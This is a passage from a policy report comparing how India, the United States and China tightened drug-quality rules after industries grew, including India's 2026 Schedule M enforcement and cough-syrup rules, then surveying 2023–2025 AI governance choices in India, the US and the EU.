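CDSCO told the states in November 2025 to start inspecting small factories and to report every month. *Schedule M Shock in Himachal* (Patel, 2026) reports that Himachal Pradesh inspected about 90 after the deadline and found ten fully compliant. The state sent notices to nearly 80 others, ordering them to correct faults at once.

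In March 2026, compliant and non-compliant factories were still operating side by side, and Abrol and colleagues reported that industry and government were discussing another year's extension. Laafon listed no extension in force as of July 2026, so the rules seem to apply to every manufacturer, although many have not complied.

### Inspections and closures since 2022

In August 2026 the junior health minister told Parliament that since December 2022, CDSCO and the states had made risk-based inspections, which target the factories most likely to have problems, at more than 1,040 sites. They had also audited more than 1,100 cough syrup makers. States had taken more than 950 actions in response.

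These numbers are large by Indian standards, but it is hard to tell how much the inspections and actions achieved. The 950 actions include warning letters, requests for an explanation and cancelled licences, and the minister gave no separate figure for closures. One factory may also account for several actions. At the rate of the past four years, the joint inspections would take about 37 years to reach each of India's roughly 10,500 factories once. States also make their own routine visits, so factories will not go that long without a visit, but the Sresan case shows that a routine visit can achieve very little.

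### The changes of 2026

In June 2026 the government deleted the word "syrup" from an entry in Schedule K, a list of exemptions from the drug rules, according to the ministry's explanation in Singh's *Govt tightens sale of cough syrups* (2026). The entry had let shops in villages of fewer than 1,000 people sell cough syrup without a full pharmacy licence. A day earlier the same newspaper, The Pioneer, had reported in *Cough Syrups to require Doctor's Prescription in India* (2026) that patients would now need a prescription for any syrup. That report was almost certainly wrong, because the ministry did not mention prescriptions and deleting a word from a list of licensing exemptions would not by itself create a prescription requirement.

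Neither version would have done much about Coldrif. A paediatrician had prescribed the syrup, so a prescription rule would not have kept it from the children, and a licensed pharmacist is no more able to see the poison than a village shopkeeper. The change may make bad batches easier to trace and recall. The ministry published its draft in December 2025 and the final rule on 9 June 2026, according to Business Today's *Do you need a doctor's prescription for a cough syrup?* (2026), so this narrow change took about six months.

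Under a rule dating from October 2025, regulators can also bar a company that submits false data from making further applications for a set period (Bajeli-Datt, 2026, *Centre debars drug firms filing fake data for regulatory approval*). Previously, they could reject the application or cancel an existing licence. The new power resembles the one the FDA used against Ranbaxy in 2009, but it covers only data that companies submit, and a syrup maker that skips a solvent test may never submit anything about it.

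India has also made QR codes compulsory on more drugs, in phases, so that officials can trace them through the supply chain, according to RAPS's *Asia-Pacific Roundup*. *Drug Companies May Be Named Publicly* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was considering whether to publish the names of companies that face suspensions, cancellations or recalls. Publishing the names would help with the credence-good problem, because buyers and hospitals could avoid the worst makers even though they cannot test the medicine.

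The most important proposal, a draft rule from November, would let state or national authorities suspend the licence for a drug as soon as it failed a government test on a critical point, such as a toxic contaminant or too little active ingredient, according to Webindia123's *Instant freeze on substandard drugs* (2026). The company would have to find and correct the cause and pass an inspection before it could resume. At present, officials must ask the company for an explanation before they can act, and the drug can stay on sale in the meantime. The draft would also have the laboratory send its report to the national regulator, the state, the manufacturer and the company that sells the drug.

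The draft came nearly two years after an official committee discussed the idea in December 2024, and the public had 30 days to comment. It would get poisoned syrups off the shelves sooner, but people might still die before any sample fails a test.

Other drafts in November would shift a little power to the national government. One would require companies to get central permission before asking a state for a licence to make antimicrobial drugs (EconoTimes, *India Draft Would Put Antimicrobial Drug Licenses Under Central Review*, 2026). Another would create a separate licence for wholesalers of bulk drugs (Bajeli-Datt, *Centre proposes separate licensing framework for wholesale of bulk drugs*, 2026). Bulk drugs are active ingredients, so this licence may not cover traders who sell only solvents.

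The ministry also proposed relaxing the revised Schedule M for medicinal gases, empty gelatin capsules and disinfectant fluids, according to IANS's *Govt proposes pharma distribution norms, eases revised Schedule M rules* (2026). The ministry's technical advisers had found that some of the rules made no sense for those products. The change looks sensible, and syrups and tablets would stay under the full rules. The same announcement included draft standards for storing and transporting medicines.

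### A new law and lighter penalties

India still regulates drugs under a 1940 law. A 2022 draft to replace it drew criticism from Dinesh Thakur, the Ranbaxy whistleblower, who said it would take away courts' power to imprison makers of substandard drugs. The government circulated a new draft, the Drugs, Medical Devices and Cosmetics Bill, in the summer of 2026. Business Standard's *Domestic medtech players seek separate legislation for medical devices* (2026) reports that makers of medical devices complained the bill was "criminalisation heavy" because a technical fault could bring them six months to seven years in prison. The bill was still under consultation in August 2026.

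Meanwhile, Parliament has softened the old law twice. According to the Pulitzer Center, a 2023 act let companies avoid jail for some serious quality offences by paying a fine of 20,000 rupees, less than $250. A second act, in effect for drugs since June 2026, replaced criminal proceedings with administrative penalties for failing to keep records or supply information, according to The Pioneer's *Union Govt decriminalises minor food drug violations* (2026). The ministry calls these violations minor and technical, and says offences that threaten public health still carry strict punishment.

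Record-keeping matters in a drug factory because inspectors rely on the records to learn whether anyone tested the solvent. But officials began few prosecutions and seldom finished them. A quick administrative fine could deter more companies than a prison term that courts almost never impose, provided the fine is large enough. A fine of less than $250 would cost almost any factory less than testing its solvents properly.

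### Whether small factories should close

If most of the small factories that filed no plan cannot meet the rules, enforcement could shut more than half of India's small drug makers. Abrol and colleagues argue against such closures. Small firms make many of the medicines that large companies sell under famous brand names, so mass closures would also affect patients who buy those brands. The FDA has seen a similar problem in the United States, where hospitals ran short of a cancer drug after one Indian plant stopped production.

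Abrol and colleagues also think small firms are not solely to blame. Large companies pay them little and late, and hire away their trained staff. Small firms have also received little public help. In a 2023 survey, only 22% of small and medium firms had used any government scheme for upgrading, manufacturing or exporting. A revamped fund for upgrading factories has approved 103 applications worth 1.05 billion rupees (about $12 million), which covers fewer than 2% of the 6,500 factories that lacked WHO certification. Abrol and colleagues want shared laboratories in each industrial cluster to test raw materials, and cheap loans for firms that make measurable progress. Neurochem's glycerine is their best evidence, because a small firm without advanced equipment found the poison once it had access to a public laboratory.

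They do not ask for leniency, however, and want the government to hold small firms to the December 2025 deadline.

Chemical Industry Digest's *Quality failures plague drug manufacturers* reports that 41 of 271 samples from small and medium firms were substandard, about seven times the national rate, and that regulators told around 30% of the factories they inspected to stop production. These figures overstate the problem at the typical small firm if inspectors went first to the factories they already suspected. Even among the inspected factories, regulators let about 70% continue production.

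Closing thousands of factories at once would therefore be a mistake, but so would extending the deadline for all of them again. About three-quarters of the firms that needed to upgrade ignored the condition attached to the 2025 extension. Some probably could not afford consultants, but others must have expected no penalty. States could start by stopping syrup production at any factory that cannot test its solvents by gas chromatography or pay a laboratory to do so. Such a factory could still make tablets while it upgraded. Few people would lose their jobs, and the measure would deal with the fault that kills children fastest.

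### India's score on the four conditions

The fairest year to start measuring the lag is 1986, when the Mumbai poisoning occurred and the government promised quality control in its drug policy. Starting from the Chennai deaths would add about 14 years to each figure.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Lag from 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Met at the start of 2026, when the last deadline passed | About 39 years |
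| Inspectors able to find breaches | Partly met | 40 years and continuing |
| Penalties that the state applies | Partly met | 40 years and continuing |
| Safer products for all buyers | No evidence that India has met it | 40 years and continuing |

The score for binding rules is debatable. The older Schedule M already bound every factory and the law already required solvent tests, so India arguably met this condition decades ago. If so, the delay lay almost entirely in inspection and punishment, and India has spent much of its effort since 2022 on the condition that needed it least.

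The visits to Sresan and to Himachal Pradesh's factories showed that Indian inspectors can find breaches when they go in. But there are too few inspectors, and they often arrive after the harm is done. CDSCO's new posts could change this if it fills them, but it had failed to fill the posts it already had.

Penalties have become more common since 2022, and Sresan's owner has spent more than a year in custody. But most of the 950 official actions could be just letters, and no published data show how many factories have permanently lost their licences.

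Safety for all buyers is the hardest condition to judge. As of March 2025 the government had not repeated its random survey of 2014–16, and routine tests cannot replace it. Without a new one, nobody can tell whether average Indian patients get better medicine than they did ten years ago.

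## How the United States and China tightened drug rules after the fact

India's slow reform could mean that governments usually fail when they regulate medicines late, or only that India managed it badly. The United States and China are useful comparisons because both made companies prove the worth of medicines already on sale. The United States began in the 1960s and China in 2016.

### The American poisoning of 1937

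Doctors had used sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, the solvent that later killed children in India. His laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, and the company sent out 633 shipments of it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

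Nobody tested Elixir Sulfanilamide on animals, although medical journals had already reported that its solvent could damage the kidneys (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They read thousands of order slips and tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle on a victim's grave, where the family had placed his medicines. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. India still has no law on compulsory recalls.

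The FDA could seize the drug only because it was mislabelled. The name "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history of the 1938 Act, *Part II*. It passed within months of the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. Companies now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also confirmed the FDA's right to inspect factories and let it ask courts for orders to stop violations. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes the FDA as changing from a policing agency that confiscated bad drugs to one that increasingly oversaw the testing of new ones.

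Congress could move quickly because the bill already existed. India had draft factory rules ready in 2018, but more than a hundred children died in India and abroad before the government adopted them. The causes also differed. Massengill unknowingly chose a poisonous recipe, which a safety review before sale would probably have caught. India's poisoned syrups generally had acceptable recipes but were made with contaminated solvent, which such a review would miss.

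### Proof that a drug works

The 1938 Act left two large gaps. Medicines already on the market in 1938 could stay there, and the FDA judged new ones on safety alone. An application took effect automatically unless the agency objected. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, for example, sold Lutrexin for threatened miscarriage and premature labour. The FDA told the company that its studies did not support its claims, but had to let the application take effect because the law required only that the drug be safe.

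Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. They produced overwhelming evidence for reform, according to *FDA and Panalba*, a report in *Science* (Mintz, 1969). In March 1962 President Kennedy told Congress that tests had failed to support at least one of the makers' claims for more than a fifth of the new drugs listed since 1956. Kefauver's bill still seemed likely to fail until news broke that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. The bill passed that autumn without a dissenting vote.

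The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which meant well-controlled studies by qualified experts, including trials in patients. It also made good manufacturing practice compulsory. Most importantly for countries that regulate late, it applied the effectiveness requirement to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938 and gave their makers two years to find the evidence.

### How 180 experts rated 3,400 drugs

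When the two years ended in 1964, 237 companies were still selling about 4,000 of these products. The FDA did not have the staff to judge them. In 1966 its new commissioner, James Goddard, hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment, called the Drug Efficacy Study.

The National Academy of Sciences assembled 180 specialists into 30 panels, each covering one type of drug. The panels used the manufacturer's case for the drug, further evidence they requested, the FDA's files and the medical literature, according to the Academy's *The Drug Efficacy Study of the National Research Council*. They judged every claim on a label separately, so a drug sold for five conditions needed five verdicts and could keep some uses and lose others.

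The panels could rate a drug "effective", "probably effective", "possibly effective", "ineffective", "ineffective as a fixed combination" or "effective but", which meant it worked with some reservation. The middle ratings gave companies a chance to produce better evidence before the FDA decided. "Ineffective as a fixed combination" applied to pills that mixed two drugs without working better than either one alone. The panels finished in 1969 and, according to an FDA rule, concluded that the evidence for these medicines was generally poor.

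The FDA made the final decisions. According to *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, by the lawyer Karst (2016), the agency told Congress in 2016 that the study had covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984, about 2,225 products had proved effective for at least one use. Roughly 1,050, almost a third of the total, could not be shown to work, and the rest were still in dispute. The FDA had earlier approved these medicines as safe, and doctors had prescribed them for years.

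In 1968 the FDA announced that its verdict on each drug would also apply to the drug's copies. It estimated that for every approved product there were about five identical or similar ones on the market, most of which it had never approved. If the original failed, its copies had to come off the market too. If it passed, each copy still needed its own FDA approval, but its maker could rely on the finding that the drug worked.

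### Upjohn's fight for Panalba

Panalba, an antibiotic made by the Upjohn Company, shows why removals took so long. It combined tetracycline, which worked against many infections, with novobiocin, which the FDA expected to cause an allergic reaction in about one patient in five. Upjohn had reported 12 deaths among patients who took it. The panels found the combination no better than its parts and wanted it off the market. But Panalba brought in 12% of Upjohn's domestic income, and 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly.

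The FDA gave Upjohn and another company 30 days to send evidence, and then 120 more. They used the time to collect nearly 3,500 letters from doctors, some of which repeated phrases the companies had suggested. Ten letters supported the FDA. In March 1969 an FDA inspector searched Upjohn's files and found controlled studies from 1960 and earlier that the company should have submitted years before. In one, a trial of 50 patients with pneumonia, Panalba worked no better than tetracycline alone. Upjohn said nobody could draw valid conclusions from the studies.

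Upjohn's congressman then arranged a meeting with Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the FDA. On the morning of 9 May, Finch's department ordered the FDA to hold a hearing, which would have kept Panalba on sale for months. About an hour later, a congressional investigator asked to see the files. Finch reversed the order that afternoon.

Upjohn sued in its home city, where a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban on Panalba. He said he was concerned only with the legal questions, and ruled that the company would suffer irreparable harm if sales stopped. Panalba sold for about $1.5 million a month, so a year of delay meant about $18 million in sales, far more than the likely legal fees. An appeals court sided with the FDA in 1970, and Panalba left the market.

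### The Supreme Court and the slow cases

The FDA could not have finished its review if every company had received a full hearing before its drug came off the market. In 1970 it wrote rules defining a well-controlled study and refused hearings to companies that had no such study. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), so a company could no longer keep a drug on sale simply by asking for a hearing. Hynson did win a hearing on its drug Lutrexin, because the Court thought it had offered enough evidence.

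The justices also rejected companies' attempts to use an exemption for older drugs. They read it as covering only medicines that had never needed an application, so a drug that had gone through the FDA since 1938 did not qualify.

Companies sued the FDA, and so did public health groups, which complained that it was too slow. In *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a federal court in Washington ruled against the agency and set it a timetable, which it missed. The suit still gave the FDA a reason to hurry that Indian regulators have rarely had.

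The last cases dragged on for decades, in a process that Lachman Consultants' *After 50 Years FDA Finalizes DESI Notice* (2026) calls long and tedious. The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open, so companies benefit from keeping it open. In 2016, about 200 of the nearly 250 product codes still listed for the ingredients in question belonged to unapproved products. The FDA did not rule on Syntest, a hormone tablet for menopausal symptoms, until May 2026, after the companies involved had withdrawn their requests for a hearing, according to the agency's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. In August it postponed the ruling's effective date for the second time, according to ModernAction's *Drugs for Human Use; Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* (2026). Five cases remain open, including one on amphetamines, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation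 (DESI)*.

Medicines from before 1938 largely escaped the review. In 1984, after an unapproved vitamin E injection was linked to the deaths of premature babies, a congressman asked the FDA which drugs were on sale without approval. The agency listed 5,150, including a group of about 2,400 that mostly dated from before 1938, such as codeine and phenobarbital, according to Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs*. A government that exempts existing products to get a law passed may still be dealing with them half a century later.

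These exceptions are few compared with the drugs whose status the review settled. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, a study of the FDA's recent decisions, treats the review as a model and proposes a new independent body to judge drugs that the agency now approves on early evidence. The review also used outsiders to make up for a shortage of official experts, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

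### China's corrupt drug agency

China had a national drug agency before it had reliable drug approval. In the early 2000s the central government took over approvals from the provinces, and makers of older medicines had to exchange provincial approvals for national ones. Officials in Beijing then had to make thousands of decisions that were valuable to drug companies in a short time. Zheng Xiaoyu, who ran the agency until 2005, took bribes worth about 6.5 million yuan (some $850,000) from drug companies. In 2006 an injection made with diethylene glycol instead of a safe solvent killed at least ten patients in Guangzhou. A court sentenced Zheng to death in May 2007, and the state executed him that July.

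The government ordered a review of past drug approvals and tightened the requirements for new ones from October 2007. Punishing Zheng did not improve the medicines already on the market. China had not required makers of older generics to show that their products matched the originals, and *Has the consistency evaluation policy of generic drugs promoted the innovation quality*, a Chinese study of the later reform, says that some were less effective and of lower quality as a result.

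Zheng's case weakens the argument that India mainly needs to take licensing away from the states, because a central agency gives companies a single office to bribe.

### The order of July 2015

In July 2015 the agency gave companies about a month to check their own clinical trial data for 1,622 pending applications. A company could withdraw an application and resubmit it later with better data, but if inspectors found fabricated data, the company faced a ban on new applications.

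This offer relied on what companies knew about their own records. Inspectors would have needed years to examine every trial, but a company usually knew which of its files would fail an inspection. By early 2016, companies had withdrawn or the agency had rejected more than 80% of the applications that needed trial data.

The withdrawals show that most applicants doubted their data would pass inspection, which is a serious problem. They don't prove that 80% of Chinese trial data were fake, although newspapers often reported that they did. Some companies probably had honest trials but poor records, and others may have found it cheaper to withdraw than to prepare for an inspection. The figure also doesn't cover drugs already in pharmacies, because all of these products were still waiting for approval.

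### Testing old generics again

In March 2016, China's government told makers of older generics to prove that their products matched the originals. This process, called the consistency evaluation, requires a bioequivalence test for most tablets and capsules. The first 289 medicines, taken from the list of essential drugs, had to pass by the end of 2018.

Few had passed by then, and in late December 2018 the agency dropped the common deadline. India similarly extended the deadline for its factory rules, for much the same reason.

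But China also pressed companies through hospital purchasing. Under the 2016 policy, once three companies' versions of a drug had passed the evaluation, public hospitals were to stop buying versions that had not. In late 2018 the government began buying drugs in bulk for groups of cities, and generic makers had to pass the evaluation before they could bid. The winners got a guaranteed share of hospital orders. In the first round, which covered 11 cities, winning prices were on average 52% lower than before.

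A hypothetical company earns 4 million yuan a year from selling a blood pressure tablet to hospitals, and a new test would cost 5 million yuan once. Under ordinary enforcement, with a 2% yearly chance of detection, it might never run the test. Under the purchasing rule, without the test it will lose its hospital sales once three rivals pass, even if no inspector ever visits, and the test pays for itself in 15 months if prices hold. If the same company earns only 300,000 yuan a year from an old antacid, it will drop the antacid rather than test it. A rule like this therefore removes bad medicines, but also some adequate ones that sell too little to justify a test.

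Lower prices also complicate the first case. If the winning bid halves the company's earnings on the tablet, the company needs two and a half years to recover the cost of the test, and a company that loses the bidding may never recover it.

### Doubts about cheap generics

Bulk buying has also made doctors suspicious of the drugs' quality. In the tenth national round, in December 2024, companies offered some drugs at very low prices, including aspirin tablets at about 0.03 yuan each, less than half a US cent. In January 2025 a group of doctors in Shanghai told the city's political advisory body that some of the purchased drugs did not work well. Zheng Minhua, a surgeon at Ruijin Hospital, complained that blood pressure would not fall and that anaesthetics did not put patients to sleep.

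The national health insurance agency sent officials to Shanghai, and they concluded that the complaints rested mainly on hearsay and impressions. Earlier government-commissioned hospital studies had found that the winning generics worked about as well as the originals. But the agency saves money through the programme, so it has a financial interest in the findings.

The same month, readers noticed that published test results for some generics matched those for the originals almost digit for digit. The drug agency blamed editing mistakes, which is possible because the figures came from summaries rather than raw data. But identical results were also the clue that exposed the laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Publishing the raw data would settle the question.

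Even an honest test shows only that the batch a company prepared for it matched the original. The company may change its ingredients after winning a contract at a very low price, and only regular inspection and independent testing of later batches can detect that. The government changed the bidding rules in 2025 to discourage extremely low offers, which suggests that officials took the risk seriously despite their public answer.

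### Scoring the two countries

This report counts the lag from 1959 for the United States, when Kefauver's hearings began to document drugs that did not work, and from 2006 for China, the year of the Guangzhou deaths. Both dates are judgement calls, but moving them by a few years would not change the comparison with India.

| Condition | United States, from 1959 | China, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
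| Binding rules | Met in 1964, when the two years of grace ended: 5 years | Partly met: the government ordered new tests in 2016 but dropped its deadline |
| Inspectors able to find breaches | Met in 1969, when the panels reported: 10 years | Partly met since 2015: 9 years to the first large check of trial data |
| Penalties that the state applies | Met by 1970, when Panalba left the market: 11 years | Largely met since about 2019, through lost hospital sales: 13 years |
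| Safer products for all buyers | Largely met by 1984, with some old drugs still unproven: 25 years | Not shown |

The American score covers only proof that drugs work, not every danger in the drug supply. The FDA's later trouble with foreign factories shows that a regulator can meet the conditions for one problem and fail them for the next. China's task was closer to India's because China had to check whether copies matched the originals, but its record is less complete. Its purchasing rules also mainly protect people who get their drugs from public hospitals. Patients who buy untested generics elsewhere and foreigners who buy Chinese ingredients may gain little.

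Still, both countries did more in their first 15 years than India did in its first 30.

### What they had that India lacked

In both countries, a national agency decided whether a drug could be sold there. An American company that lost at the FDA could sue, but it could not seek a licence from a friendlier state, as companies in India often can. Zheng's crimes show that a national agency can still make bad decisions, and Finch's intervention shows that a minister can pressure it. A congressional committee with the right to see the files stopped Finch.

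The United States and China also made companies justify drugs already on sale again, which may be the most important difference from India. Each company had to submit evidence to the American panels or the Chinese evaluation, and a company that submitted none lost the right to sell its drug. In India's survey of 2014–16, the government had to find the bad tablets one sample at a time, and a drug stayed on sale unless it failed. India has no programme like the American and Chinese ones for generics that it approved before it required bioequivalence tests.

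The third advantage was that a company whose drug failed the review lost its market without a prosecution. In the United States, the drug became unapproved and nobody could lawfully ship it. In China, hospitals stopped ordering it. India's system of notices and replies lets a company delay, or the state relent, at several points. India's public hospitals could copy the Chinese rule without a new drug law, because they already choose their suppliers.

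Both countries also found ways around their shortage of inspectors. The FDA borrowed 180 specialists, and the Chinese agency made companies screen their own applications under threat of inspection. India used a weaker form of the Chinese approach when it asked small factories for upgrade plans, with little threat behind the request.

The American review took 22 years from the 1962 law to settle most cases, and more than 60 to near completion. During that time, patients kept paying for drugs that did nothing. Economists have also argued that the 1962 standard made new medicines slower and more expensive to develop, although that effect comes from testing new drugs, not from reviewing old ones. In China, companies paid millions of yuan to retest a single drug, and many abandoned products instead. Chinese drug prices did fall, but because of bulk buying, which could have happened without the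 tests and may now be putting quality at risk.

The United States and China both tightened their rules without closing thousands of factories at once. The United States removed products one class at a time and left the companies in business, while China let the market for each drug shrink to the makers that had passed its review. India's revised factory rules apply to a whole plant, so enforcing them can stop every medicine it makes on the same day. Officials who fear shortages will hesitate to enforce them.

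## 2023–2025: Governments put AI capability ahead of AI rules

India, the United States and China all tightened their drug rules after the industry had grown. With AI, governments could still choose whether to build the industry or write the rules first. That choice became urgent after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next three years, India and the US federal government built up their AI industries and left most binding rules for later. The European Union passed its rules first, then proposed to delay some of them.

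| Government | What it promoted | Binding rules that applied anyway | What it postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Cheap computing, Indian-made models, start-ups | General laws on information technology and crime; rules for banks and other regulated sectors | Duties specific to AI, independent audits, a right of appeal |
| United States (federal) | Data centres, AI exports, research | Consumer protection and other general laws; state AI laws | A national AI law; compulsory reporting of safety tests |
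| European Union | Public supercomputers, European model makers | Bans on some uses of AI; duties on makers of general-purpose models | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring |

### India drops a rule after two weeks

In April 2023 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*. Two months later the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) indicated that it would regulate AI after all, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023).

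On 1 March 2024, weeks before national elections, MeitY told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, links the notice to an answer Google's chatbot Gemini had given a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

The notice did not explain which platforms it covered, what made a model unreliable, or what would happen to companies that ignored it, as Nachiappan (2024) observes in *India's Nimble AI Approach*. It had no legal force because advisories are not binding in India, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. Start-ups protested that it could put them out of business and would favour large companies that could afford to comply. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by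 India", IPRMENTLAW (2024) reports. On 15 March MeitY replaced it with a notice that only required companies to label unreliable models, according to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*.

Nachiappan sees the reversal as a sign of agility. Pattanaik worries that a single ministry that can make rules without a vote in Parliament can drop them just as easily. Both have a point. MeitY was right to withdraw a notice that nobody could have followed, but it did not replace it with a better-drafted safety test.

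### Subsidised chips and voluntary rules

On 7 March 2024, between the two notices, India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). According to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the mission would provide at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. It would also finance start-ups and Indian-made models. Its safety component consisted of technical tools, guidelines and checklists that developers could use to assess themselves.

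By the end of August 2025 the government was offering more than 38,000 GPUs at subsidised rates. It was also covering up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models. Equity made up 60% of that support, so the state would own part of companies it might later have to regulate.

These figures appear in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted and the ministry released on 5 November. One of its seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The committee thought existing laws could address many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". The IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

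But the committee described serious gaps in those laws. It could not tell how the categories in the main information technology law, which Parliament passed in 2000, applied to software that generates its own content. Parliament had passed a data protection law in August 2023, but it had not taken effect when the committee wrote. The committee also found that officials and regulators often lacked the technical knowledge to manage AI risks. India's drug regulation had the same weakness, since the law required solvent tests but there were too few people to check them.

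In December 2025 a junior minister told Parliament that India's AI governance guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he also confirmed that they created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. A company that ignored the guidelines would therefore face a penalty only if it also broke a law.

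### Washington removes rules while states add them

President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The department had proposed a rule but not completed it when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later Trump signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed agencies to find any action taken under Biden's order that might hinder American "dominance" in AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

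The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It promised faster permits for data centres and help for companies exporting American AI, and it told agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding that state money. The plan kept some safety work, including research into how models reach their outputs and how to control them, and gave a federal centre the job of setting standards with industry. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed these parts, but none of them required companies to do anything before releasing a model.

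Congress passed no general AI law in these years, though in May 2025 it did make it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. States went further:

- Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. In 2025 it moved the start date from February to June 2026.
- Texas passed a law in June 2025 that bans a short list of harmful uses, such as building AI to encourage suicide.
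- California passed a law in September 2025 on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Large developers must publish their safety plans. All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise the alarm about catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.
- New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

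The protection for employees would have been useful in the drug industry, where Ranbaxy's fraud came to light because a manager left and wrote to regulators. But California's maximum fine is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of 11 December, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones and to deny some federal broadband money to states with those laws. The order named only Colorado's law. It could not repeal any state law, because only a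 court or Congress can override one.

The US federal government fits the definition of a capability-first strategy less well than India does. Trump's officials wrote of an "early stage", which suggests that rules might come later. But the December order called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override stricter state laws, and it did not mention tightening the standard as the industry grew. This is closer to Thierer's permissionless innovation. MeitY's committee, by contrast, wrote that India might make some voluntary measures compulsory "as the industry matures".

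### Europe legislates first and then asks for more time

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are heavier for the most powerful ones. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

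European governments also wanted AI companies of their own. France set aside more than a billion euros for public supercomputers, according to a collection of essays from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that strict duties on general-purpose models would make Europe less competitive. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had reportedly encouraged them. The final AI Act still included binding duties for these models.

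The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August. Most duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026. But on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until the supporting technical standards were ready, or at the latest until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws. At the end of 2025 the European Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed to the delay.

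The proposal resembles India's extensions for small drug factories, but Europe had a better reason for delay. Standards bodies had not finished the documents telling companies how to comply, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the law. Indian factories already had a published text to follow. Both delays still put companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because those that waited saved money. Europe's experience also shows that a government that passes a law early, rather than putting capability first, can still lack the people and instructions to enforce it promptly.

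### Four reasons to wait

Supporters of capability first rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from official documents and commentary, it has five premises:

1. Early rules fit badly, because lawmakers do not yet know what will go wrong.
2. The cost of early rules falls mainly on small firms.
3. Rivals abroad gain if one country regulates first.
4. A domestic industry teaches the state what to regulate.
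5. The state can add rules later.

India's notice of March 2024 is good evidence for the first premise. In the essay *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, the economist Rajagopalan (2026) defends waiting on these grounds. She argues that premature rules may be unenforceable or do harm where most sectors are still adopting basic digital tools, so a government should build institutions, record what goes wrong and regulate step by step. She calls regulating AI like pharmaceuticals a bad trade for India "before you know what the side effects actually are".

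India regulated its own generic drugs much more loosely than that comparison suggests, even though it already knew about the worst hazards. It also knows about some of the hazards of AI. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad whose family lost its subsidised rice because the state's computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. The system cut off thousands of families, who then had to prove that they were poor. No law required an official to review the decision. Lawmakers could have created a right to such a review at once, because it would not depend on any forecast about future AI.

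Governments can learn from waiting to regulate only if someone collects the evidence. Rajagopalan herself notes that India's national database of AI incidents and its safety institute's testing benchmarks were not yet operating in February 2026.

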